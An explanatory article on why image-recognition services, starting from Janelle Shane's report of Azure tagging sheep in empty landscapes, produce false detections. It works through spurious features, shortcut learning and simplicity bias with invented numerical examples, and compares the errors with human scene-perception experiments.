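# Why image-recognition services report objects that are not there: the case of sheep in empty fields

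## What did the Azure service report, and what kind of error was it?

Image-recognition services are programs that take a photograph and return words for what it shows. Companies rent them over the internet to make picture libraries searchable, to screen uploads and to describe images to people who cannot see them. One of their better-known mistakes is to report an object that is nowhere in the photograph, apparently because the surroundings are the ones in which that object usually turns up. The standard example is sheep in an empty field, and the service behind it is the computer vision API of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. (An API is an interface through which one program sends another a request, here an image, and gets an answer back.)

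The example comes from Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who trains neural networks as a sideline and writes about their stranger outputs on her blog, AI Weirdness. Her post was online by 3 March 2018, and Nautilus republished it on 6 March as *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*. For a photograph of a green, treeless landscape, the Azure service had returned a caption and a set of tags that mentioned sheep. A tag is a word that a service attaches to an image as a whole, usually with a score. Shane zoomed all the way in, inspected "every speck" and found no sheep. A second landscape also got the tag; she knew there had been sheep nearby, but none were in the frame. She shows a third example and says the network reported sheep every time it received a landscape of this type. The second photograph was also tagged "rainbow", though it didn't contain one, and she guesses that a wet, rainy scene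 was enough to produce that tag.

These are false detections, which are reports of objects that are not in the image. The hillsides are empty scenes, which show an object's usual background without the object. Background here means everything in the image except that object, including any other objects.

Shane's evidence is three photographs and the phrase "every time", with no number given. She does not say how many landscapes she submitted or how she chose them, and she had no control set of other scenes without sheep, such as beaches, deserts and wooded hills, to show how often the tag appeared there. "Treeless grassiness", her phrase for what the network had taken "sheep" to mean, is a good guess at the trigger, but hills or grey light could also contribute. Later in the post she gives a slightly different account, in which networks match patches of fur-like texture together with a lot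 of green. That can't be quite right for a hillside with no fur on it, unless the network mistook rough grass for wool. The two accounts imply different results for a smooth lawn, so a few photographs of lawns would have helped to distinguish them.

Shane's text doesn't quote confidence scores either, although the service returned them at the time. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that a model attaches to its labels. On 3 March, a reader of Lexica's *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?* (2018), a MetaFilter thread about Shane's post, gave the same service a painting of Jesus holding a lamb and pasted the raw output. It contained the tags "person" at 0.98 and "cellphone" at 0.87, and the caption "a man talking on a cell phone" at 0.47, but didn't mention a lamb. A score of 0.87 means an 87 per cent chance of being right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that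 its scores match how often its labels are right. Still, it matters whether Azure gave "sheep" a score of 0.3, a weak guess that a customer could filter out, or 0.99.

### Sheep in odd places, and a second program

The rest of the post is about real sheep in places where sheep are rare. Shane had started a Twitter thread to collect pictures of them. Sheep indoors were labeled as cats. Sheep in someone's arms or on a leash were labeled as dogs, sheep in cars as dogs or cats, and sheep in water sometimes as birds or even polar bears. Sheep with orange paint on them were labeled as flowers, and goats in trees as birds. These are missed detections, which are failures to report an object that is present, and most of them also involve a false detection of something else.

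Shane explicitly attributes the empty-hillside results to Azure, but at the end of the post she mentions that for the Twitter thread she mostly used NeuralTalk2, another program that writes captions for images. She does not say which program produced each label, but the cats and dogs are probably mostly NeuralTalk2 results. The post therefore does not show that a single network finds sheep in any grass and only in grass, because one program's behaviour is weak evidence about the other's. Jisc's *Tag Images*, a public demonstration that runs an image through both Azure's and Amazon's tagging services, similarly warns that results may vary because each service uses its own model.

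Shane reports that Azure also had a reputation for seeing giraffes everywhere, owing to a "rumored overabundance of giraffes in the original dataset". The Daily Dot reflected this reputation when it joked that CaptionBot, a Microsoft captioning demonstration, assumes everything is giraffes when in doubt. But Shane describes the surplus of giraffe pictures only as a rumour, and the joke does not confirm it. A model that treated trees as evidence for giraffes might well behave the same way without any surplus.

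### From pixels to a caption

Services of this kind perform several operations that are easy to confuse. Tagging, as Microsoft now describes it, returns words for the image, which may name the setting as well as the main subject. Object detection is similar but adds the coordinates of a box around each thing it names. Captioning produces a sentence. Shane describes tags and a caption but no boxes, so the output did not show where on the hillside the sheep were supposed to be, and she had to search all of it.

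The tag was wrong by Microsoft's own definition of a false positive, which is an output that is absent from the ground truth (what human judges find in the picture). Microsoft's *Computer Vision API (v3.0)*, a later reference manual for the service, offers a possible defense because it describes tags as words "relevant to the content" of an image, and sheep are arguably relevant to a pasture.

The best public account of the machinery of that period comes from Microsoft's own researchers. Fang, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, took the 1,000 commonest words in a large set of human-written captions and trained a detector for each of them, verbs and adjectives included. Nobody drew boxes around the objects. All that the training procedure had to go on was whether a word occurred in the description of an image. For each of 12 × 12 overlapping regions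 $j$ the network computes a probability $p_j$ that the region corresponds to the word, and a formula combines these into one number for the image:

$$p(\text{word}) = 1 - \prod_{j}\,(1 - p_j)$$

If the regions were independent, this would be the chance that at least one of them shows the thing. The formula suits an object that sits in one place. It behaves oddly with weak evidence spread over a whole picture: if each of 144 regions of grass gets a mere 0.02 for "sheep", the image gets $1 - 0.98^{144}$, about 0.95. (That is arithmetic on the formula, not a finding of the paper, and training on enough captioned grass without sheep would push the 0.02 down.)

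In *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild* (2016), Tran, He and colleagues kept the general scheme but replaced the detector. Their system uses a 50-layer neural network to convert the image, a grid of colour values, into features, which are numbers that measure patterns in the image. The early layers detect roughly edges and colours, and the later ones detect textures and parts of objects. Training, rather than a programmer, determines these patterns. The network then averages each feature over all positions in the image. For each possible word, it computes a weighted sum of these averages and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

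The averaging probably matters for sheep. In a photograph of a distant flock, grass fills most of the positions and so supplies most of the average. This follows from how an average works; Tran and colleagues do not discuss it. A network can learn features that respond strongly to a few woolly pixels and hardly at all to grass, but the design does not guarantee that it will.

The 2016 design scores each word separately, so a high score for "grass" doesn't lower the score for "sheep", and an image may have low scores for every animal. A model of this type can therefore report no animals. This also counts against an explanation from a commenter in Lexica's thread, who attributed many of these mistakes to forced choice, meaning that the program has to pick something. Forced choice might explain why a program built differently would label a sheep in a kitchen as a cat, but it is a poor explanation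 for a "sheep" tag on a photo of an empty hillside.

The system then applies a threshold, the score above which a label is shown or acted on. Fang and colleagues set theirs based on precision, the share of a detector's reports that are correct on images held back from training. The words that pass go to a language model, a program that has learned from captions which words tend to follow which, and it writes a number of candidate sentences. While building a sentence, their system can use any of the 100 most frequent words, and any word that followed the previous one somewhere in the training captions, even if no detector reported it. A caption could therefore mention sheep solely because of word patterns in the training captions, which is a second way for an absent object to be reported. This can't be the whole explanation for Shane's hillsides, since "sheep" was also among the tags.

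Another network then ranks the sentences by how well they match the image, and a small statistical model estimates a confidence score for the top-ranked sentence. Tran and colleagues trained the confidence model on about 2,500 captions that people had rated as excellent, good, bad or embarrassing. When the score falls below 0.25, the system replaces the sentence with the template "this image is about" plus the top-scoring visual concept. The template is a sensible precaution against garbled sentences, but it repeats the error if the top concept is a sheep that isn't there.

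The paper's ratings give some idea of how often such a system went wrong. With the confidence step switched on, judges rated 24.8 per cent of captions bad or embarrassing for photographs from the collection that supplied the training captions, and 44.3 per cent for photographs from a different collection. These figures don't give a rate of false detections, because "bad" covers captions that miss the point of a picture as well as captions with errors. On a set of Instagram pictures, the captions judged bad had an average confidence of 0.26, with a wide spread, so many of them must have been above the 0.25 cut-off.

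### Was this the system that Shane used?

In March 2018, the Azure service probably used the system that Tran and colleagues describe, or a close relative of it. They write that they deployed their system as part of Microsoft Cognitive Services, the product family that included the vision API, and Microsoft's research division also credits the project with both the captioning cloud service and CaptionBot. In October 2020, Microsoft announced a new captioning model for Azure and compared it with the one it had used in its products since 2015, a period that includes March 2018.

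The output in the MetaFilter thread is also consistent with this. Besides the two scored tags, it lists 16 words without scores, including "holding", "yellow" and "old", as one would expect from detectors that learned their vocabulary from captions. Microsoft's *Describe Image*, which documents version 3.1 of the service, gives a sample answer with the same structure, unscored tags followed by scored captions. Microsoft's version 3.0 manual describes the caption as based on a collection of content tags, so a wrong tag can carry over into the caption.

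This evidence does not establish which model handled Shane's requests. Microsoft may have retrained the classifiers between 2016 and 2018 without announcing it, and the short list of scored tags may have come from a different model than the caption. The 2016 paper is therefore useful for understanding the kind of system Shane used, but it provides little evidence about the specific weights or training pictures.

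### Four kinds of picture

Shane's examples vary in whether there is a sheep and whether there is grass. The table shows what a model that relied heavily on grass would report for each of the four combinations.

| | Grass in the background | No grass in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep in the image | Flock on a hillside: reports sheep, correctly | Sheep in a kitchen: reports no sheep, perhaps a cat (missed detection) |
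| No sheep in the image | Empty hillside: reports sheep (false detection) | Kitchen without sheep: reports no sheep, correctly |

Researchers call each of the four cells a group, a subset of the data defined by object and background together. Such a model makes no mistakes on the ordinary pictures, flocks in fields and kitchens without livestock, so its flaw shows only in the other two groups. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives examples of the same two errors with different animals: a network fails to recognise a cow on a beach, and a lush hilly landscape with no animal in it may get the label "herd of grazing sheep". For multimodal models, language models that also take images as input and answer in text, the error in the lower left cell counts towards the hallucination rate, the share of images without a given object in which a model reports that object.

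The two errors need not occur together, and a little algebra shows what it would take. Suppose that the total evidence for "sheep" is a constant $b$, plus $a$ if the shape of the animal is present, plus $g$ if there is grass, and that the service prints the tag when the total exceeds a threshold $t$. A false detection on the empty hillside means

$$b + g > t,$$

and a missed detection in the kitchen means

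$$b + a < t.$$

Both can hold at once only if $g > a$, that is, if grass counts for more than the sheep does. Either error alone requires much less. If grass and animal count equally, a low threshold produces sheep on empty hillsides and no missed sheep in kitchens, and a high threshold does the opposite. (A real model has thousands of features, none of them cleanly "grass" or "animal", and a kitchen may count as evidence against sheep, which would loosen the condition.)

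It therefore matters that Shane used two programs. She attributes the error on empty hillsides to Azure by name, but a model could make that error and still recognise sheep perfectly well in kitchens and cars, if it had learned to treat grass as sufficient evidence of sheep too. To show that grass outweighed the animal, the same model would need to both report absent sheep and miss visible ones at the same threshold, and the post does not clearly show this. Azure did miss the lamb in the painting, but that is only one picture, and a painting may not be representative of photographs.

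### Spurious features

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) describes the error in the lower left cell more precisely. Its main example is the hummingbird in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Many of the hummingbird photographs also show a bird feeder. Plenty of feeders have no hummingbird at them, so the feeder is only a correlated feature, meaning one that often appears with the object. It becomes a spurious feature when the model uses it as evidence for the object. It becomes a harmful spurious feature when it is enough by itself to make the model report the absent object, so that a photograph of a feeder with no bird is labelled "hummingbird".

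Neuhaus and colleagues point out that people also use context to become more certain of what they see, and there is nothing wrong with a model becoming more confident that a blurry white shape is a sheep because it is in a meadow. The spurious feature becomes harmful when the model reports a sheep based on the meadow alone.

Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder visible in 15 per cent of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15 per cent. That was enough for four different ImageNet models to label pictures of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". A sheep detector might likewise learn to associate grass with sheep, even if many of the sheep in its training images stand in barns.

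They also describe a variant in which two classes share a feature that appears more often with one of them in the training data. Bees and hummingbirds both visit flowers, and hummingbird feeders have parts that mimic flowers. A photograph of bees on such a feeder is labelled "hummingbird", although the bees are plainly visible. The sheep in the kitchen looks like a case of this. If cats appear in kitchens far more often than sheep do, a kitchen can count towards "cat" strongly enough to outweigh the visible sheep.

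In these terms, the usual explanation of the Azure result is that grass was a harmful spurious feature for "sheep". The photographs contained no sheep and the tag still appeared, so something in the background was enough to produce it. But it is an inference that this was the grass, and that the model came to use grass because its training pictures showed sheep on it. Shane's remark that the trainers supplied lots of images with sheep in them describes how such systems learn in general, not Microsoft's data. Neuhaus and colleagues could count feeders because anyone can look through ImageNet. Tran and colleagues name ImageNet and one other public collection among their sources, but also a set of images crawled from commercial search engines. Microsoft has not disclosed what the service's training data contained in March 2018, so nobody outside the company can count how many of its sheep were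 standing on grass.

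## Why would a network learn that grass means sheep?

In most collections of photographs, grass is good evidence for sheep, and the usual training procedure gives weight to whatever is good evidence. Whether that weight grows large enough for grass alone to produce the tag depends mostly on how well the network recognises the animals themselves and on how many empty fields its training set contains. An example shows how, using invented round numbers rather than Microsoft's data.

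The training set has 10,000 photographs. Sheep appear in 1,000 of them, and 950 of those show grass. Of the other 9,000, 450 show grass. For a model that could see only whether there is grass, the best estimate is a simple share:

$$P(\text{sheep}\mid\text{grass}) = \frac{950}{950+450} \approx 0.68$$

Without grass the share is 50 in 8,600, or 0.6 per cent.

A network can also look for the animal, so add a detector for the shape of a sheep. It fires on half of the sheep photographs, because many sheep are small or distant, and on 1 per cent of the rest (pale boulders, perhaps, or poodles). Assume that the two cues are independent given the label: among sheep photographs the detector fires as often on grass as off it, and the same holds among the others. The expected numbers, which include some half photographs, are these:

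| Cues in the photograph | With sheep | Without sheep | Share with sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass and a detected shape | 475 | 4.5 | 99% |
| Grass, no detected shape | 475 | 445.5 | 52% |
| Detected shape, no grass | 25 | 85.5 | 23% |
| Neither | 25 | 8,464.5 | 0.3% |

An empty hillside belongs in the second row. The detector correctly finds nothing, but the best estimate of the chance that sheep are present is still 52 per cent, because in this collection a field with no visible sheep shape is about as likely to have sheep too small to detect as to have none. This figure can be badly off for customers' photographs, where the proportions are different. The sheep in the kitchen belongs in the third row, at 23 per cent. With a threshold of 0.5, this model would report sheep on the empty hillside and miss the sheep in the kitchen, which are the two errors in Shane's post, even though it estimates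 the odds in its training set perfectly.

The independence assumption is probably false, because distant flocks are mostly outdoors, but it has little effect on the result. If all 500 undetected sheep photographs and all 90 of the detector's false alarms were on grass, the 52 per cent would become 58, and at the opposite extreme it would become 50. The detector's hit rate matters far more. If it detected sheep in 95 per cent of the sheep photographs, the figure would fall to about 10 per cent.

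### How training arrives at the weights

Nobody enters these percentages. The last layer of the network adds up evidence, as in the earlier formula with a constant $b$, a weight $a$ for the animal and a weight $g$ for grass, and converts the sum into a score $p$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + a\,x_{\text{shape}} + g\,x_{\text{grass}}$$

Each $x$ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it isn't. The label $y$ is 1 for a sheep photograph and 0 otherwise. The logistic loss measures how bad the score was:

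$$\ell = -\,y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

Its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with a weight, is the prediction minus the label, times the feature:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial g} = (p-y)\,x_{\text{grass}}$$

Training repeatedly moves each weight a small step against its gradient. Here $g$ is the weight that connects grass to the label "sheep", and $p$ is the network's predicted probability that a photograph contains sheep. A photograph of sheep on grass raises $g$ in proportion to $1-p$, and a photograph of an empty field lowers it in proportion to $p$. A photograph without grass doesn't change $g$.

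Early on, when the model has learned only that a tenth of the photographs show sheep, every score is 0.1. The 950 sheep photographs with grass each push the grass weight $g$ up by 0.9, and the 450 grassy photographs without sheep each push it down by 0.1, for a net push of 810. The same sum for the shape weight is 441. The grass weight therefore grows almost twice as fast, although grass is the less reliable sign of sheep. Sheep appear in 68 per cent of the photographs with grass, against 85 per cent of those where the detector fires.

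Starting with the shape doesn't prevent this. If the model has already fitted the shape weight and gives grass no weight, the upward push on $g$ is about 522. Of that, 450 comes from the 475 photographs of sheep on grass in which the detector missed the animals. Each of these has the label "sheep" and a score near zero, and grass is the only cue left that can reduce the error. The empty fields exert little downward push because their scores are near zero too. So $g$ rises until their scores are high enough for the downward push to balance the upward one, which happens at $b=-5.8$, $a=4.6$ and $g=5.9$. These weights reproduce the table and meet the condition for making both errors, which is that grass counts for more than the sheep does.

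A real network also has to learn its shape detector during training. The detector improves through the same difference between prediction and label, passed back through the layers. When a model already scores flocks highly because of the grass, less of that difference remains to improve the detector. In the example, fitting grass first cuts the initial push on the shape weight from 441 to 174.

### Why a large background has an advantage

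In a network that averages its features over the image, as Microsoft's 2016 captioning system did, the area that grass and sheep cover matters as well as whether they are present. If a grid of 49 positions has grass in 40 and a sheep in one, and the grass and wool features each have strength 1 where they occur, the averages are 0.82 for grass and 0.02 for wool. The gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by the averaged feature, so the same error changes the grass weight forty times as much as the wool weight. A strong wool feature can make up for this difference, but the network has to learn that feature first.

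In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015), Misra, Zitnick and colleagues chose a pooling method to suit each task. They averaged over a 12 × 12 grid to capture the context of the whole image, and used the "at least one region" formula of the 2014 Microsoft system to decide whether an object was there.

Size may matter even before any pooling. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that networks first learn the features that vary most across the raw data, which are often background or colour. It tests this on handwritten digits, with 90 per cent of the low digits coloured red and 90 per cent of the high ones green. The red-green split accounted for a quarter of all the variance in the images. A field that fills most of a frame should account for much of the variance too, although hillsides are very different from digits on a plain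 background. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, similarly says that a model may rely on the person in a picture to recognise a frisbee, because people are usually larger and so easier to detect.

### What would correct the weight, and why it is often missing

In the example, only the 450 grassy photographs without sheep lower the grass weight. With 50 of them instead of 450, the score of an empty hillside rises from 52 to 91 per cent. With 4,500, it falls to 10 per cent. People tend to photograph objects rather than empty scenes, so a collection assembled around objects probably has too few empty fields, though the number in any commercial training set is unknown. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) deliberately created the extreme case with computer-generated pictures of dogs. In one of their training sets, 97 per cent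 of the bulldogs are in a jungle and no other breed is, so no picture counts against the jungle as a sign of bulldogs.

Labels are another difficulty. Hardly anyone captions a hillside "no sheep", so the training procedure needs a rule for objects that a caption doesn't mention. If it skips them, empty fields do nothing to lower the network's score for sheep. If it treats them as absent, as Misra and colleagues' training data did, empty fields do lower the score, but captions also leave out objects that are in the picture, which Misra and colleagues call human reporting bias. For 73 kinds of object, they compared captions with separate, much fuller object labels for the same photographs. The kind that people most often left out appeared in captions only about half as often as in the pictures, and for many kinds most of the omitted objects were small or medium-sized.

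On its own, reporting bias weakens the link between grass and sheep in the example. If captioners overlook 200 of the 475 undetected flocks on grass, those photographs count as evidence against that link, and the 52 per cent falls to 30. It also harms the shape detector, because training penalises it for finding small sheep that nobody mentioned. Misra and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on such labels imitates the annotators, so its score estimates whether a person would mention the object. They therefore split the prediction into two parts, whether the object is visible and whether it is worth mentioning, and gave the second part features of the whole image. A model without that split combines the two predictions, so its score can reflect the scenery, which is fair evidence of whether someone would mention sheep.

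Cropping can even produce false examples. Training programs commonly cut a random piece out of each photograph and keep the label, so a crop of a flock on a hillside may contain only hillside and still count as "sheep". If cropping removes the animals from a fifth of the 950 sheep photographs with grass, the training set has 190 pictures of bare grass with the label "sheep" and 450 without it. The score that best fits those labels is about 30 per cent for bare grass, even for a model that can detect sheep perfectly. Neuhaus and colleagues found that in ImageNet test images of the classes "balance beam" and "puck", cropping often removes the object. Random training crops are usually less likely to keep the middle of the picture, so the problem is likely to be worse in training, but they give no count for either.

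### Would a better sheep detector be enough?

In the example, grass is useful because the detector is poor. A better detector therefore seems like an easy remedy, and much of the theoretical work is about whether it would succeed.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* offers the broadest account. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same source but fails on images from elsewhere. Training a network to tell classes apart selects any feature that is enough to separate them, and the usual loss encourages learning to stop once the network has found a simple predictor. In the paper's toy experiment, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners, and a small network learned the positions instead of the shapes. A convolutional network could not have used that shortcut because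 it applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in the image, so the architecture matters as well as the data. Because this account assumes very little, it can't predict how much weight a network will give to grass.

Simplicity bias is the more specific claim that training prefers simple features even when complex ones are at least as good. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. They proved, for a small network and an artificial dataset, that training relies almost wholly on a feature that needs one straight cut and nearly ignores an equally predictive one that needs more. They also trained four standard image networks on pairs of pictures joined together, either a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten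 one above a truck. Shuffling the vehicles among the test images had essentially no effect on the outputs, while shuffling the digits made them useless. One of the networks reached 95.4 per cent accuracy on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn. In another experiment, with artificial data, small networks relied exclusively on a simple feature that could be right only 95 per cent of the time, although several complex features were always right.

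If grass is like the digit and the sheep is like the truck, this explains a lot. But Shah and colleagues say that the simplicity of spurious features is a hypothesis. Mucsányi and colleagues support it for backgrounds by arguing that one can recognise a texture from very small parts of an image. But wool is a texture too, and it isn't obvious why it should be harder to recognise than grass. In a picture of a distant flock, the clearer advantage of grass is that it covers more of the image. The experiments look artificial because, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature. Researchers therefore build datasets in which the features are easy to identify, unlike photographs, which don't put each feature in a separate half of the image.

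In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) explain why networks rely on the background without assuming that they detect the animal poorly or that the background is a simpler cue. They assume that the animal's shape determines the label perfectly, that a linear rule can predict the label from the shape, and that the background matches the label only most of the time and is independent of the shape within each class. In the simplest version of this task, the linear rule with the widest margin between the classes ignores the background entirely. Classifiers trained on more realistic images still use the background, for two reasons.

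One is geometric. The more varied the pictures, the larger the weights needed to separate all of them by shape with a given margin. (The paper shows this increase by experiment and doesn't claim to explain it.) It can therefore be cheaper to let the background handle the typical pictures and to fit the shape weights only to the exceptions. Let $r$ be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all pictures. The weight on the background then satisfies

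$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{background}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

When there are few exceptions, $r$ is close to 0 and the background's weight is close to 1 or higher. That is enough for a change of background to reverse the answer for a picture at the margin. If the exceptions are as demanding as the whole set, $r$ is 1 and the background gets no weight.

The other reason is statistical. The first training steps move the background weight in proportion to $2q-1$, where $q$ is the share of pictures in which background and label agree. In the sheep example they agree in 9,500 of 10,000 pictures, so this value is 0.9 out of a possible 1. Later steps correct the weight slowly, because by then most pictures have good scores and the gradients are tiny. The background's share of the output shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so the share left after a thousand steps isn't halved until step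 one million. To isolate the effect, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the typical pictures in a balanced set until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The copies added no new information and didn't change the geometry, yet networks trained on the larger set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

A better detector would help greatly in the example but would not guarantee a zero weight for grass. The theorems cover only linear classifiers. According to the paper, deep networks will probably fail in further ways on real photographs.

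### What recent work adds

Work from 2025 and 2026 conflicts with parts of this picture. The 2020 shortcut paper attributes some of the preference for simple functions to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites studies of untrained networks in which architecture alone can account for the preference, and identifies the ReLU, a common component that sets negative values to zero, as critical. Changing the optimiser may therefore achieve little. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which deeper nonlinear networks had a stronger shortcut bias, and describes linear models as unbiased. Nagarajan and colleagues' linear classifiers still used the background, so a model with no preference for easy features can still learn a shortcut from a lopsided dataset.

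Papers disagree more sharply about what happens once a network has learned the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network learning a label that depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is on, with an easier linear cue added to the data. In that analysis, the easy cue competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes the reverse. Once the network has fitted the shortcut, the pictures that match it contribute little more to the gradient, so the exceptions gain relative weight, and in capable models this can be enough to overcome the bias. With the invented numbers, empty fields and sheep off grass rise from 5 per cent of the total error at the start to half of it once the model has fitted grass. The two results come from different set-ups, and neither concerns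 photographs of sheep. Which of them applies probably depends on whether the network can build a good detector from the exceptions.

The other dispute is whether more data removes shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* holds that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset grows. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a condition under which they would. They treat learning as compression, counting the bits needed to describe the rule and the bits needed to describe the labels that the rule doesn't predict. In the sheep example, knowing about grass shortens the ideal description of the 10,000 labels by about 3,000 bits, and adding the shape detector saves another 420 or so. A detector that takes 1,000 bits to describe isn't worth adding at that size, but with 100,000 photographs in the same proportions it saves 4,200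 bits and is worth adding. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks on a partly artificial benchmark switched features in the order this predicts. They also identify cases where more data does harm, because it makes complicated but unreliable cues from the surroundings worth learning. In the sheep example, the larger dataset improves the model, but the model still uses grass. The 52 per cent figure already assumes the shape detector, and it stays the same when every count is multiplied by ten.

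### Why the usual test doesn't expose the problem

Developers normally set some photographs aside at random before training and test the model on those. The share of grassy photographs that contain sheep is about the same in the test set as in the training set, so grass predicts sheep about equally well in both.

Suppose the test set is another 10,000 photographs from the invented source. The rule "grass means sheep" gets 95.0 per cent of them right. The rule "a detected shape means sheep" gets 94.1 per cent, because it misses half the sheep photographs. A model that uses both cues with a threshold of 0.5 also scores 95.0 per cent, because it makes the same decisions as the grass rule.

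A careful developer would notice that 32 per cent of the sheep tags are wrong and might look at the pictures. But the problem becomes harder to notice as it gets worse. With only 50 grassy photographs without sheep in each set, test accuracy rises to 99 per cent and only 5 per cent of the sheep tags are wrong, while the score for an empty hillside rises to the 91 per cent calculated above. Neuhaus and colleagues say that monitoring test performance can't detect a similar error, in which bird feeders are labelled "hummingbird", so people are likely to notice it only after the model is in use.

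Relying on a spurious feature can raise a model's score even on test images. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the influence of such features from one model, its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. They regard this as a fairly good sign, because part of the drop came from pictures, such as the cropped balance beams, where the model had correctly named an object that was not visible.

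A test set with different backgrounds is better, but it may still have no empty scenes. Lynch and colleagues tested with dogs in front of new backgrounds, and they used a captioning program to discard any generated picture whose caption didn't mention the animal. The resulting test set can show that a model confuses a bulldog with a corgi because of a jungle background, but it has no pictures of a jungle without a dog.

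## Why can the wrong label have a high score?

In the invented training set, a photograph of grass in which the detector finds no sheep gets a score of 0.52. This is arguably reasonable, because grass is real evidence for sheep, and a program that ignored it would do worse on blurred or distant animals. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) criticise recent research for overlooking this and dismissing frequent pairings of object and background as "spurious correlations". One of their examples uses CLIP, a model that matches images with short descriptions. CLIP recognised a car in a photograph with a score of 80 per cent, but when given only the part of the picture containing the car, it labelled it "plug", at 46 per cent. They also cite an experiment on part of ImageNet in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds recognised nearly 75 per cent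 of the images that a classifier trained only on objects got wrong.

In the other CLIP example, the background made the result worse. CLIP recognised the apple with a score of 99 per cent when shown it alone, but labelled the whole photograph "tennis ball" with a score of 89 per cent. This wrong label scored higher than the correct label for the car, which the background had helped CLIP to recognise.

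### People use the background too

Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1970s. In an experiment that Stephen Palmer published in 1975, students saw a line drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, and then had to name an object. ShortCutsTV (2017), in a teaching handout, gives the results for the 64 students whose data he kept:

| What the students saw first | Example | Objects named correctly |
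|---|---|---|
| A scene that suits the object | Kitchen, then a loaf | 83% |
| No scene | A loaf | 63% |
| A scene that doesn't suit the object | Kitchen, then a drum | 49% |
| A scene that doesn't suit the object, which resembles something that would | Kitchen, then a mailbox shaped like a loaf | 40% |

Students identified objects more accurately in a suitable scene than in an unsuitable one. They were least accurate with the mailbox, presumably because some of them mistook it for a loaf. The equivalent error for a sheep detector would be to label a pale boulder in a meadow as a sheep.

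The handout also describes a 1981 experiment that more closely resembles the case of sheep in empty fields. Brewer and Treyens had people wait in an office, then took them to another room and asked what they had seen in the office. Almost a third remembered books, although the office had none. However, the experiment tested memory, and the participants could no longer look at the office when they answered.

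Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, set a task more like a tagging service's. Each of 96 students read the name of an object, for example "fire hydrant", and then saw a drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, which is too short to move the eyes to a second spot. A dot then marked one position, and the student said whether the named object had been there. Students missed 24.9 per cent of the objects that stood in their normal places and 45.0 per cent of those that broke some rule of ordinary scenes. The second group included objects that floated in the air or were far too large, so the 45.0 per cent doesn't show the effect of an unusual background alone. For objects whose only oddity was the kind of scene, such as a hydrant in a kitchen, the paper reports a smaller loss. Its measure, $d'$, describes how well people distinguish present objects from absent ones,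 and it fell from 1.70 to 1.42.

The scene also affected the students' false detections. In a kitchen scene, they were more likely to report an absent frying pan than an absent truck.

The scene may have changed only what the students were willing to guess, not what they saw. In principle $d'$ allows for a readiness to say yes, but in this experiment it was calculated using absent objects of which 70 per cent suited the scene, even when it measured performance on objects that didn't. Hollingworth (1998), in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, repeated the experiment and found the same advantage for objects that suited the scene. The advantage disappeared in versions that controlled for the readiness to say yes, or that made people choose between alternatives. In one version, people did better with objects that didn't suit the scene.

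Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, mention that critics of the early studies found the effect difficult to replicate. But *The influence of scene context on object recognition is independent of attentional focus* reports a clear effect. People named 63.0 per cent of objects correctly on suitable backgrounds and 49.7 per cent on unsuitable ones, even though the pictures were matched for how much object and scene looked alike. Naming doesn't exclude educated guesses either, so this doesn't settle the matter. If Hollingworth is right, the scene affects people roughly as the grass weight affects the network, by adding a guess about what is likely to be there.

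### Likely and visible are different claims

The objection is therefore right that background is evidence. *The role of context in object recognition* (Oliva and Torralba, 2007) describes context as an estimate of the probability that an object is present, along with its likely position and size. A tag is a stronger claim, because it means that the object is in this picture. Grass can make sheep more probable, but it can't show that any are visible.

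When context helps people recognize an object, there is usually something in the image for them to interpret. Oliva and Torralba show a blurred street scene in which people see a car and a pedestrian, although the two blobs are the same shape, with one turned by 90 degrees. People use the street to interpret each blob, whereas Shane's hillside had nothing on it to interpret as a sheep.

In an experiment by Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) with low-resolution images, people who saw only the surroundings of a hidden object recognised it about as accurately as people who saw only the object. But asking what the hidden object is presupposes that there is one, so the result is not a counterexample. A tagging service has to determine whether there is an animal at all.

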